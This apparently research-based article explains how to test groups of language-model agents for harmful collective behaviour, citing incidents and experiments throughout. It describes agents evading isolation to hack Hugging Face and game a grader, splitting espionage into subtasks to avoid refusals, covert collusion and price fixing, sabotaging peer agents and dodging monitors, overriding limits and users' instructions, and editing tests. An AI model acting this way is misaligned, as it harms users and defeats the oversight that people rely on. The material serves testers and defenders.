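# Safety of Interacting AI Agents: How to Test Groups of Language-Model Agents and Detect Malicious Collective Behaviour

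## What a multi-agent system is and how a group of agents can do harm

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents found a way to message one another during a cybersecurity test in which OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. Roughly 700 of them joined in hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation group METR, reports that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how an automated scorer graded their tests.

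A large language model (LLM) is the type of program behind ChatGPT. An LLM agent is an LLM that acts in steps towards a goal, using tools, memory and an environment it can change. A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents whose outputs can affect one another through messages, shared files, joint decisions or delegated tasks. Companies build these systems to split a large job into parts that agents can work on at the same time. Developers mostly test models one at a time, which is a safety problem because a group can do things that none of its members does alone.

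### How an agent works

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an agent as a model and two layers of software. The model plans. The harness turns the model's text into actions, such as running a program or opening a web page, and turns the results back into text for the model. The scaffold supplies the tools, files and memory. The agent repeats a loop of planning, acting and observing until it finishes or a person stops it. A chatbot that answers one question and stops has no loop, and the report does not count it as an agent.

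The same loop fits into three short equations, which Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, give for each step t:

aₜ = π(hₜ)

oₜ = E(aₜ)

hₜ₊₁ = f(hₜ, aₜ, oₜ)

Here hₜ is the agent's history so far, which at the start holds only the task, and π is the rule by which the language model picks an action aₜ from that history. The environment E returns an observation oₜ, and the function f adds the action and the observation to the history. In the paper's example, an agent searches for the word "pandas" and finds five matching files. The history then contains both the search and its result whenever the model picks another action.

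In the third equation, anything that enters the history can change every later action, and in a group, some of that history comes from other agents.

### Ways of connecting agents

*SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, defines these systems as having more than one participant that others can address separately. The number of different models doesn't matter, so ten copies of one model are ten agents if others can address each copy separately. A program that drafts an answer, criticises the draft and checks it is one agent if all those steps happen inside a single participant.

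In a common arrangement, one agent, the orchestrator, splits the user's request into subtasks, assigns them to worker agents (subagents), tracks their progress and decides whether to continue, change the plan or stop (*InconLens*, 2026). In Microsoft's Magentic-One, an example in *DiLLS* (2026), the orchestrator directs separate agents for browsing the web, handling files and writing code. Ordinary products work this way too. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) mentions Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, which delegates subtasks to subagents.

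In a debate, several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own. A vote or a judge model then decides the final answer. This is meant to cancel out errors, but agents that run on the same model or read the same sources tend to make the same errors. Yang and colleagues warn that their agreement can then make the evidence seem stronger than it is.

Agents can also work side by side as peers. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes swarms of up to 80 agents that spent 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all of them shared a forum and a code repository. (The games were bad.)

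The loosest arrangement is the open network, where agents with different owners interact on the public internet. Reid and colleagues grade deployments by how much governance the agents share, from a single organisation running all of them, through several organisations agreeing on rules, to no authority overseeing the whole system. When they consulted companies in mid-2026, they found that few of them connect agents on purpose. Agents can still interact when, for example, two assistants working for different people edit the same document, calendar or codebase, so a company may be running a multi-agent system that nobody designed.

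### Topology and shared state

The communication topology of a system is the pattern of who can send messages to whom. A small firm might have three agents, one that reads incoming email, one that drafts requests, and one that can make payments. The reader sends messages to the drafter and the drafter sends messages to the payer, with no other links, so the topology is a chain. *MOC* (2026) writes such a pattern as a table A of zeros and ones, in which Aᵢⱼ = 1 if information flows from agent i to agent j. Here A₁₂ and A₂₃ are 1 and every other entry is 0. An instruction hidden in an email can reach the payer only if it survives the drafter's rewording.

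If every agent can send messages to every other agent, all six entries off the diagonal become 1, and the reader's text can go straight to the payer. A full network of n agents has n(n − 1) one-way links, which makes 6 for three agents and 90 for ten. Running that many links takes a lot of resources. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026) found that only the full network brought agents to consistent agreement in its tests, but this network also gives a planted instruction the most routes.

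Agents can also influence each other through shared state, which is anything (a file, a memory store, a database) that one agent can write and another can read later. If the three agents are in a chain again but share a notes file, the reader might save a supplier's new bank details on Monday and the payer might look them up on Thursday. No message has passed between the two and A₁₃ is still 0, but the payer has acted on the reader's text. As Yang and colleagues point out, shared state can bring an influence back after the original exchange has ended, so switching off the reader on Tuesday would not have prevented this.

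Designers can choose how much memory agents share. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) compares private memory for each agent, one common store, and a hybrid in which agents keep their own record of events but share the procedures they have learned. Agents can also share state in places that no designer intended. The Hugging Face agents kept their message board in the cache of a repository that OpenAI had provided for installing software.

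The way agents are organised affects how much they amplify errors. Kim and colleagues compared 260 configurations, holding tools, prompts and computing budget equal. When agents worked separately and the system only pooled their results, it amplified errors 17.2 times. When an orchestrator checked results before combining them, the factor was 4.4. These errors were mistakes rather than sabotage. An attacker who takes control of the orchestrator can control the whole group.

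### What counts as malicious collective behaviour

Malicious collective behaviour is harmful conduct that several agents produce together, whether someone instructed or compromised them or they arrived at it on their own. The cause matters a great deal to investigators.

Sometimes an outsider steers the group. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, by Anderson, describes how a hacking group called GTG-1002 used Anthropic's model Claude for espionage, as Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The hackers had Claude break the campaign into subtasks that looked harmless and then had separate Claude subagents carry them out, so no single subagent had much reason to refuse. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report by Hammond, Chan and colleagues for the Cooperative AI Foundation, cites a 2024 experiment by Jones and colleagues that measured the advantage of splitting up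 work. Individual models succeeded less than 3% of the time at generating vulnerable code, while a capable model with strict safeguards, paired with a weaker model whose safeguards the experimenters had broken, succeeded 43% of the time.

A second possibility is that an attacker compromises one agent while the rest stay honest. The honest agents may still do the damage. Yang and colleagues describe attacks in which hostile content passes through honest specialist agents until it reaches one with a privileged tool. They also distinguish an attacker who controls one agent from one who controls shared infrastructure, such as the message router or the memory store, and can therefore affect every agent.

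Agents may also be told to collude, so far mostly by experimenters testing whether models can do it. In a study by Motwani and colleagues, summarised by Hammond and colleagues, one model had to hide a message in innocent-looking text so that a second model could decode it without an overseer noticing. GPT-4 succeeded 26% of the time and the older GPT-3.5 18%. These figures measure ability and don't show whether a model would try this unasked.

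Some agents also collude on their own. Anthropic put between three and eight agents in a pricing game and told each to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by round three, although nobody had suggested it.

An investigator can look for an intruder or an order when a person has steered, hijacked or instructed the agents, but will find neither when the agents arrived at the conduct themselves. The distinction is less clear in real cases. For example, an agent that joins late and takes an assignment from another agent does have an instruction to collude, but no person wrote it.

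The word "malicious" describes the agents' conduct. Reid and colleagues use terms such as "planning", "negotiating" and "colluding" for patterns of behaviour and their effects, without implying human-like understanding or intent. This usage is practical because an observer can check whether agents fixed a price or broke into a server, but has no comparable way to check whether they meant harm. Hammond and colleagues note that it is hard to speak of an intent to collude at all in simple trading programs. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, they ascribe a goal when doing so helps to predict what happens. It makes little sense to say that a single termite has the goal of building a mound, but we can predict a colony's behaviour rather well by assuming that the colony has this goal. Behaviour of this kind is emergent, which Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting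 AI*, define as behaviour of a whole system that nobody can deduce from its individual components, because it arises through their interaction.

"Harmful" also needs a narrow definition, because groups of agents do many strange things that hurt no one. Yang and colleagues count a change in behaviour as a security failure only when it violates a stated property or boundary. A tester who adopts that rule has to write down the boundaries before the agents start.

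### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of multi-agent systems by whether the agents share a goal and whether anybody wants them to cooperate.

Miscoordination happens when agents have the same goal but fail to fit their actions together. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which drivers move right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they move left. The specialised models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations (77.5%), while models without the special training failed in 2 of 40 (5%). The experimenters deliberately chose conflicting rules, so the result measures the effect of incompatible conventions and is little evidence of how often they occur. GPT-3.5 is also an old model, but newer ones still miscoordinate. In an early version of Anthropic's game-building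 experiment, 18 of 30 agents that came online together gave their branch of the code the same name.

Agents with different goals are in conflict when they fail to reach an outcome that would leave some of them better off and none worse off. In GovSim, a test by Piatti and colleagues, agents share a resource such as a lake full of fish, and each gains by taking more. Even the most advanced of the 15 language models tested sustained the resource in only 54% of cases. Once one agent takes too much, others often take more in response, and the stock collapses.

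Collusion is cooperation that nobody outside the group wants, and it is usually secret and harmful to a third party. German petrol stations began to adopt adaptive pricing algorithms widely in 2017, and where two stations competed, adoption raised margins by 28%. The evidence that these algorithms learned to collude is the rise in margins, and they were far simpler than LLM agents. For a system with a set task, it is more useful to define collusion narrowly, as coordination by some of the agents towards an aim that conflicts with the system's assigned goal. These agents form a coalition.

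Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as models become more capable and communicate better, but conflict and collusion may get worse because they stem from the agents' goals. Remedies for one problem can also worsen another. Anderson argues that agents with a strong habit of deferring to a group will collude more easily, and that training agents to resist exploitation may make them more aggressive.

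Behind the failures Hammond and colleagues see seven risk factors, a list they do not regard as complete:

- information asymmetries: one agent knows something that another does not
- network effects: a small change in some agents or links alters the whole group
- selection pressures: training, or competition among products, favours bad dispositions
- destabilising dynamics: agents that adapt to one another fall into feedback loops
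- commitment and trust: agents cannot make believable promises, or can make believable threats
- emergent agency: the group has abilities or goals that no member has
- multi-agent security: having many agents opens new ways to attack and new places to attack

### Learning from context and learning from training

An agent can pick up bad conduct in two ways, which the equations above help to distinguish. The first is learning in context, which changes the history h. The agent reads a message, a file or the result of its own last action and then behaves differently, while the underlying model stays unchanged. Clearing the history removes the change, unless the agent has saved what it learned to memory or to a file that it or another agent will read later.

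Training changes π by adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds to any text. Clearing the history does not undo this change, and every agent that runs on the trained model starts with it.

Both context and training may have influenced the agents in the Hugging Face attack. Anderson cites agents that reasoned they should carry on because their peers were doing so, which is influence through context. But OpenAI also believes that training its models to serve as subagents had made them more willing to defer to other agents. In 2025, Epoch AI observed that many multi-agent set-ups relied on elaborate prompts, and it expected developers to move on to training agents to work together. If that is right, more of a group's habits will be stored in the models' weights, and nobody will be able to read them in a transcript (the record of an agent's messages, actions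 and, where available, its written reasoning).

The two can also combine. Hammond and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat, a small open model, on 120 invented documents which mentioned that certain prompts can manipulate language models. Then they asked it for film reviews that would earn the highest possible score. When the model had been led to expect another language model as the judge, it tried to hijack the scoring in 4% of cases, and it got the judge to return 1,000 on a scale from 0 to 10. It never tried this when it expected a human judge. When asked for the lowest score instead, it adapted the trick and obtained −1,000, which none of its training examples had shown. The model learned the trick in training, but whether it used the trick depended on what it read about its judge.

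## How to test for effects of interaction

When a group of agents breaks a rule, their interaction may not be the cause. One member might have broken the same rule alone, or a group of five may have broken it simply because five agents have five chances to do so. To find out whether interaction made a difference, a tester has to compare the group with a baseline, and the right baseline depends on what effect the interaction might have had.

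According to Anderson, as of August 2026, system cards (the documents in which developers describe a new model's abilities and safety) contained almost no tests for effects of interaction. The exceptions were Vending Bench Arena, in which agents compete to make money, and some basic capability tests for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

### Why testing each member is not enough

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the same 12 jobs to a single agent and to an organisation of agents running on the same model. Ten of the jobs were consulting assignments modelled on conduct that US federal agencies had penalised, such as discriminatory lending. In the organisations, agents with roles such as research director or web-search intern emailed one another and produced a joint proposal. Other language models graded each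 proposal for business value and for "ethics", defined as adherence to the principles Anthropic publishes for Claude.

In one assignment, a bank wanted 25% more profit from lending and had noticed that poorer households and some minority communities paid the most in fees and refinancing. A single agent refused to target them and proposed fairer loans. Its response scored 7 out of 7 for ethics and 2 out of 7 for business. An organisation of agents proposed seeking customers in areas where households earned less than $45,000 and preparing documents to defend the practice to regulators. Its response scored 2.5 for ethics and 5.5 for business.

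With Claude Opus 4.1, organisations scored 2.92 points lower for ethics than single agents. Single agents refuse more often, and a refusal earns full marks for ethics, but the gap was still 2.27 points when Shen and colleagues left refusals out. Human raters who did not know the source of each proposal also scored organisations lower, giving them 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1 and single agents 0.72. The automatic grader gave them 0.42 and 0.85, respectively.

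The transcripts suggest two causes. Most agents saw only a narrow part of the job, such as the financial projections, and didn't consider the ethics of the whole. When an agent did object, others ignored its emails and then stopped writing to it.

The gap also depends on the model. To compare Opus 4.1 with the newer Opus 4.5, Shen and colleagues fitted this equation:

score = β₁ · group + β₂ · newer model + β₃ · (group × newer model)

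"Group" is 1 for an organisation and 0 for a single agent, and "newer model" is 1 for Opus 4.5. The gap between organisations and single agents is β₁ for the old model and β₁ + β₃ for the new one. In consulting, the ethics gap shrank from −0.483 to −0.045 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a software task about recommending news, β₃ was zero, so the gap did not change. Opus 4.5 recommended less misinformation both as a single agent and in organisations, but organisations still scored 0.142 lower. GPT-4.1 showed no clear gap, because its single agents scored badly too. These results are good evidence that a gap can exist, but developers have since released newer models, so they are a poor guide to its size today.

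Members can also pass a perfect test and still fail together. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, prove this for corrigibility, the property that an agent lets people oversee it and switch it off. They build on a 2017 model by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in which an agent can act at once, wait for a person's approval or switch itself off. Acting has an uncertain payoff u, and switching off pays 0. Waiting lets the person block a harmful action, which is worth more when the agent is unsure about u and less when the person chooses erratically. If the agent's belief about u is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and β measures how erratic the person is, the agent prefers to wait when

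|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β)

In the paper's example, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and one manager oversees both. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other to lose 0.48. With σ = β = 1, the threshold is 0.5, so each agent would wait if the other were off. But the campaigns share a budget, and running both yields 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂.

Suppose agent 2 launches its campaign without asking. What agent 1's campaign would add is now

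z = (0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂) − u₂ = 0.4u₁ − 0.4u₂

Agent 1 believes z has a mean of 0.384 and a variance of 0.32, which lowers the threshold to 0.16. It launches too, because if it waited, the manager might run only the other campaign, which agent 1 expects to lose money. Agent 2 reasons the same way. In the only pure Nash equilibrium, where neither agent gains by changing its own choice, both override the manager. A tester who examined each agent with the other switched off would have passed both.

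If the payoffs add up, then z equals u₁, so the other agent drops out of the calculation and corrigible agents stay corrigible together. Agrawal and colleagues report failures under several other payoff rules. Their analysis mainly covers two agents and one person. The agents choose at the same time, cannot communicate, know each other's beliefs and never revise their own. The proof shows that the failure is possible, but not how often LLM agents would behave this way. Such results are also sensitive to the model's details. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* finds that in a related model with a single agent, small changes, such as giving human feedback a cost, can make the agent incorrigible.

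### Four roles of interaction

Yang and colleagues distinguish four roles that interaction can play in a failure, and each calls for its own evidence.

| Role | What interaction does | Comparison that would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited | Little: the failure is about as likely and as serious without it | Remove the relation and find that the failure persists largely unchanged |
| Amplified | Makes a possible failure more likely, more lasting or more harmful | Remove the relation and find that the failure shrinks |
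| Composition-induced | Produces a failure that no agent or step produces separately | Test the parts separately and together, and find the failure only in the combination |
| Structurally multi-agent | Forms part of the definition of the failure, as in collusion | Keep the agents and their relation, and vary its form or conditions |

Removing a relation means deleting one link, shared file or delegated permission and leaving the rest of the system unchanged. This works for the first three roles because testers can still define the failure without the relation. For example, an agent can leak a password with or without other agents present, so a tester can count leaks in both conditions.

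Collusion requires at least two agents that can affect one another, so a test that removes every way for agents to interact cannot show what causes collusion. A tester can learn more by leaving two sellers in the same market with the same private channel and varying how much they would gain by fixing prices. CalBench, a privacy test that Yang and colleagues discuss, similarly keeps the agents' private information constant while varying the models and the rules for coordinating.

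In these terms, the advertising agents' failure is composition-induced, since it disappears when either agent is switched off. The gap in the consulting tasks looks amplified, but its cause is less clear because an organisation exchanges messages, divides the work and uses more computation all at once. Shen and colleagues narrowed the difference by giving the single agent a list of the roles and asking it to simulate the discussion. To isolate the effect of the messages, they would also have needed to test a group that could not send any.

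### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An agent has to write a program that passes a file of automatic tests, and it must not edit that file. The tester runs the job with one agent, then with five agents that each do the whole job on their own copy without contact, and finally with five agents that do the same but can message each other.

| Condition | Runs | Runs in which any agent edited the tests | Share |
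|---|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 200 | 8 | 4% |
| Five agents, no messages | 200 | 37 | 18.5% |
| Five agents with messages | 200 | 92 | 46% |

The rise from 4% to 18.5% comes from counting five agents instead of one, not from interaction. If each agent independently has a 4% chance of editing the file, the chance that at least one of the five does so is 1 − 0.96⁵, or about 18.5%. The further rise to 46% is due to the messages, because nothing else changed. That rise is 27.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 19 to 36.

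This effect is amplified, because agents sometimes edited the file without any messages. The failure would have been inherited if the last group had also stayed at 18.5%, and would have looked composition-induced if only that group had ever edited the file.

A test can miss an effect of interaction if the model is weak. If connected agents edited the tests in only 2% of runs but finished the program in only 10%, they may have been too disorganised to cheat. Shen and colleagues saw such disorganisation with GPT-5-Mini, whose agents often failed to send emails or format them correctly. As a result, single agents frequently did better business work than organisations. A tester should therefore report how much work each group completed alongside how often it broke the rule.

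### Designing the test

The tester first states the boundary that the agents must not cross, in words specific enough for an observer to check. An observer can check "no agent edits the test file", but "the agents should behave well" is too vague.

The tester next decides which models will make up the group and what roles, instructions and tools they will have. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, advise configuring agents exactly as the organisation will deploy them, because a new tool or a reworded prompt effectively creates a different agent. They also suggest rewording prompts without changing the meaning, to see whether the group's behaviour depends on trivial details. If agents can create other agents, the tester must also decide which agents count as members, since the share of bad agents can change during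 a run.

Testers should choose a topology that suits the question they are testing. Replacing a chain with a full network usually also changes the number of messages and the amount each agent reads, so a difference in results may have several causes. Yang and colleagues recommend changing one feature at a time where possible and otherwise reporting everything that changed.

Shared files and memories need the same care, including a clean copy for every run. Even then, runs can affect each other unexpectedly. Anderson describes cybersecurity tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which instances of Anthropic's model Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other runs, and used accounts that other agents had created. Those runs were no longer independent, so counting them separately would overstate the evidence.

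The tester also decides which messages each agent can read and which part of the system a monitor can watch. A monitor that follows only one agent may miss conduct spread across several agents, so a test with such a monitor cannot support a claim about the whole group.

Agents behave differently each time, so one run is weak evidence. Agents in the same group also influence one another, so each run should usually count as one observation. For example, 200 runs with five agents each provide 200 independent observations, not 1,000. If a failure never occurs in n independent runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, which is 1.5% for 200 runs. To study rare failures, Reid and colleagues recommend provoking them rather than repeating normal conditions many times, for example by adding a faulty agent or cutting off a tool.

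Finally, the tester chooses which outcome to count. In the invented example, 46% of connected groups edited the tests. If 230 of the 1,000 agents in those groups did so, the rate per agent is 23%. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees only "a cheating rate" cannot tell which it is. If a language model does the counting, Reid and colleagues advise checking it against human judgements and repeating the check whenever the task, the topology or the models change.

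### Tracing an attack through the group

A final count shows that something went wrong, but not where. Yang and colleagues describe an attack as a chain that runs from the adversary's position, through the interfaces that carry its influence, to the resulting risk to the system. The adversary may be an outsider or a user, or may control a member of the group or shared infrastructure. The interfaces are the points where content enters, messages pass, stored information spreads, agents use their authority, a group commits to a decision, or a safeguard intervenes.

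Their example is control-flow hijacking, in which outside content redirects the work of a group. In a benchmark called CFH-Hard, the chain runs as follows:

1. An outside adversary controls some content that the system reads.
2. The content enters the system as permitted input.
3. Trusted agents pass its influence on in their messages.
4. An agent with the power to run code or send emails acts on it.
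5. The system has now used its authority for a purpose that nobody approved.

If an agent saves an intermediate plan and another agent uses it later, the chain also passes through stored information. Each step can look valid to the agent that performs it. The violation becomes visible only when someone traces the request's origin and permission through the whole chain.

Testers should measure several steps in the chain leading to the final action. Two systems might both prevent that action in 90% of attacks, even though one stops the malicious content at the point of entry and the other stops it only after it has reached four agents. The second system has much less room for error. When no adversary is involved, testers can start the chain at the first boundary that an agent violated.

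### What existing evaluations leave out

In their survey, Yang and colleagues audited 44 works whose main contribution is a security evaluation of multi-agent systems. Most of these works cannot show what interaction contributed. Only 6 of the 21 works that studied inherited or amplified effects compared the group with a single agent. Only 12 of the 36 that studied effects with no meaningful single-agent version varied the relation in question. Some works belong to both sets. The remaining works may well have found real failures, but those failures might have had little to do with interaction.

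The audit also found problems with measurement. Thirteen works calculated an attack success rate, but they counted different events, so their rates may not be comparable. Twenty examined full records of what the agents did, but only one of those, Agent-BOM, also mapped which events depended on which. Such a map does not prove that one event caused another, and Yang and colleagues recommend replaying the run with the suspected link changed or removed. Only 18 of the 44 works stated exactly how many agents they used, which makes the others hard to repeat.

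Nearly all the evaluations took place in closed systems. In 42 of them the membership was fixed, and in the other two, agents had a limited ability to create new agents under a single administrator. The evaluations therefore provide little evidence about open networks, where strangers' agents come and go.

### From the laboratory to real use

A well-controlled comparison can still measure the wrong thing. Reid and colleagues ask five questions about the validity of a test, which are easy to apply to the invented example:

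- content validity: does the test cover the situations that matter, such as tight deadlines or agents that know different things?
- criterion validity: do its results agree with a trusted standard, or predict what happens later?
- construct validity: does editing the file really amount to cheating, or did some agents correct a genuine mistake in it?
- external validity: would the agents do the same in a company's own code?
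- consequential validity: what harm follows if the test is wrong and the company relies on it?

No single test answers all five, so Reid and colleagues propose four stages that gradually expose more of the world to possible harm. Testers begin with simplified simulations, then move to a sandbox, a realistic but isolated environment. Next, they run a small pilot with extra human supervision, followed by full deployment with monitoring. If the results of two stages conflict, testers should find out why before continuing. Good pilot results can be misleading, because close supervision may hide coordination problems that emerge once supervision is reduced.

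For results from simulations, Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the observed failure rate by a safety factor that grows as the simulation gets less realistic. With a factor of 5, a rate of 2% becomes 10%. The factor is a matter of judgement, and it makes no difference when no failures were observed, because the rate stays at zero. A more cautious tester could multiply the upper limit on the failure rate instead. For 0 failures in 200 runs, that limit is about 1.5%, which a factor of 5 raises to about 7.5%.

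Agents may also notice that they are being tested. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to obtain the answers to their cybersecurity evaluation, so the test itself shaped what they did. Other agents might behave better in a test than in deployment. In a group, one agent that recognises the test can tell all the others, and the resulting change in behaviour will look like an ordinary effect of messages. Searching the transcripts for remarks about being tested helps, but Reid and colleagues warn that an agent's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision. A transcript without such remarks is therefore weak evidence that the agents believed the situation was real, and testers still need to compare the results with the same agents' behaviour in a pilot.

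## What agents do when goals are vague or in conflict

People rarely spell out every limit on a job. A goal is underspecified when it leaves out limits or priorities its author would want respected. Anthropic gives the example of "buy me new shoes", which omits the size, the budget and the date by which the buyer needs them. A human assistant would work these out or ask, but an agent may take the words literally.

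Many limits omitted from an agent's instructions don't matter while it works alone. For example, an instruction to translate a program into another language seldom adds "and leave your colleagues' accounts alone", and the omission is harmless if no other agent is using the server. If a second agent is working there, each may undo the other's progress, and each sees the damage but not the instruction that led to it. An agent that is good at removing obstacles will then treat the other agent as an obstacle. *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* (2026), a paper about power grids, lists the usual causes of such conflicts: incompatible goals, competition for resources, incomplete information, divided authority and bad timing. Someone writing instructions with only one agent in mind has little reason to mention any of these.

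### Three agents and one server

In an experiment published in August 2026, Anthropic gave three agents, all copies of the same model, tasks that could not all succeed. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and a fourth machine held a backend (the part of a web service that users don't see) written in Python. One agent had to migrate the backend to Rust, another to Go and another to TypeScript, and at first none of them knew about the others. Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model and watched each for four hours.

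All the models quickly assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose, and they began sabotaging the others while protecting their own work. They disabled one another's accounts, ran programs that kept shutting down rival programs, and disguised their own code as routine maintenance or as the work of another agent. Some of the malicious code copied itself. The agents sometimes recognised the harm. One running on Mythos Preview considered locking the others out, called this "potentially harmful to real colleagues", and weighed that harm against having a server that nobody could use.

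Anthropic sorted the runs into four types by how they ended. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one refused to go on, and by truce if all of them agreed on a resolution. Runs that had not settled after four hours counted as unresolved. Most runs with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were unresolved, with dozens in the latter group. Runs with Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 mostly settled within two hours. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, and Sonnet 5 had the next-highest share.

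In many truces the agents wrote apologies into the project's files, removed their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in. One agent running on Opus 4.8 wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" but that it had behaved badly.

With 120 runs, a result of 98% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 94% to almost 100%, so it is unlikely to be far off by chance. But the truce rate measures only how the runs ended. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, an agent first won by force, then restored the others' access and made peace, and Anthropic counts these runs as truces. Sabotage could therefore have occurred in every run despite a truce rate of 98%. Anyone deciding whether to put these agents on a real server would also need to know how often agents attacked each other and how much damage they did before making peace.

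### Capability and conduct

Greater capability did not simply bring better conduct. Anthropic found that its Mythos models, the strongest it tested, often locked the other agents out before they resolved anything. A more capable agent can negotiate better, but it can also break into things faster, and if its instructions mention neither, the agent decides which to do. The newer models were clearly better at ending conflicts, but none of the models reliably avoided starting them.

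Anthropic suspects that two things matter besides skill. One is whether an agent considers the other agents' goals and likely reactions. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to do this and kept escalating, citing their instructions as justification. The other is whether an agent knows when to stop and defer to a person, which is in tension with the independence that makes agents useful. Anderson blames over-eagerness and expects that as developers train agents harder to finish their tasks, ever smaller mistakes will cause conflict, even among agents meant to cooperate.

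Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5, describes one such mistake inside the company. A faulty set-up sometimes started several Mythos 5 agents in the same working directory, where they shared files and a limit on how often they could call a service. The agents were solving maths problems, so their goals did not conflict. Many nevertheless killed the agents they shared resources with, and some disguised their programs or launched decoys to avoid being killed. Some wrongly believed that an automatic safeguard was reacting to certain words in their reasoning, and decided to avoid those words.

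Anthropic's monitoring, which covers most of its internal traffic to the model, found no other case of this kind. Anthropic describes such fights as rarer than attempts to get round restrictions, which occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. But most completions probably come from agents that don't share a workspace and so have no other agent to fight. The rate among agents that share a workspace by accident could be far higher, and nobody has published it.

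Limits can also fail when one agent instructs another. In another case from the system card, a person had told a supervising agent and its subagent not to edit a running job. Both acknowledged this, but the subagent then cited an instruction from the supervisor as permission to edit it. Newer models seem better at following explicit limits, though this helps only when someone has written the limits down. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than earlier models to ignore such limits, although in rare cases it still overstated what the user had authorised.

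### When the agents make peace and the users lose

In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents settled the dispute with a tournament, agreeing to compare how well the application performed in each language and keep the winner. The Rust agent had helped to choose the test. In its reasoning, it predicted that Rust would probably win, called the idea "self-serving but genuinely principled", and reminded itself not to appear to be picking a measure that favoured Rust. Rust won, and the Go and TypeScript agents politely gave up the codebase.

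Each agent had been told to produce a particular version, and none had been asked for the fastest one, but two of them dropped their instructions because of a deal their users had never seen. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the experiment, concludes that agents should not decide for themselves whether they have done what the user wanted. This seems right, although it is hard to say what else the agents could have achieved by themselves, since their three instructions were incompatible. The best response was to stop and report the conflict, as agents did in many of the other truces. Anthropic's category of "truce" therefore covers both agents that handed the decision back to people and agents that made it for them, and a tester should count these separately.

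Agents do not always drift into agreement. On Anthropic's server, many of the older models' runs reached no agreement in four hours. *Dynamic Governance of Multi-LLM Agent Systems for Collaborative Conversational Outcomes* (2026) claims that two agents with opposed goals converge on agreement whatever the starting conditions, and end up satisfying neither goal. That claim concerns conversations, where an agent loses nothing by agreeing.

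Users can lose out even when their wishes are compatible. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba on everyday tasks in which several simulated users had to share something, such as a budget or a group food order. In all four environments, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everybody. Depending on the model and the environment, agents stalled as the team grew, overrode other users' requests, or made unsupported claims about other people. Some of the gap may come from lost information rather than from agents serving different users, because a single agent sees every user's request.

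The remedies that worked suggest gaps in the instructions. When agents shared a budget, results improved if someone had named a team leader and stated the priorities clearly. For group orders, blocking each agent from ordering until it had read its messages helped. Paliskara and colleagues compared this block with simply rerunning the failed orders, some of which would succeed by luck the second time. The block rescued more of them.

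### Flooding a queue

Agents can also harm one another without a dispute, by using up a resource they all need. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They soon set up background programs that requested a slot 30 times per second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

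That is about 20,500 requests for every accepted job. The missing limit was on how often an agent may ask. When only one agent asks more often, it does no harm and gets its job in a little sooner. When every agent does it, the requests fill the bandwidth and cause longer delays, which make asking even more often seem sensible. This can happen without any agent being hostile. The numbers come from one run, so they show how bad the problem can get but are weak evidence of what typically happens.

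Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on rules for sharing, but notes that its success would depend on the agents' prompts, their motives and the model's willingness to cooperate. Agents could use the same forum to agree on a minimum price instead of a fair queue. In Anthropic's pricing game, the agents did agree on a minimum price.

### Building a game together

Shared code is harder to manage than a queue, because agents depend on the content of one another's work. Anthropic gave its game-building swarms a goal with almost no detail about who should do what. It tried three prompts, but the choice of prompt made little difference. In one, it told the agents to form teams. In another, it prescribed the teams. In the third, it appointed one agent as CEO and told the rest to take assignments from it.

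The choice of model made a large difference. Programmers propose a change to shared code through a pull request, and the change takes effect once someone merges it. In swarms of 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 opened 980, but few were closed. The proposals often clashed, and the agents abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs.

A high merge rate can mean that agents cooperate well or that they avoid each other, so Anthropic also measured code sharing. Let w be the share of a file that a given agent wrote. The rest of the file, 1 − w, is the work of others. The agent's score is the average of 1 − w over all files, weighted by w:

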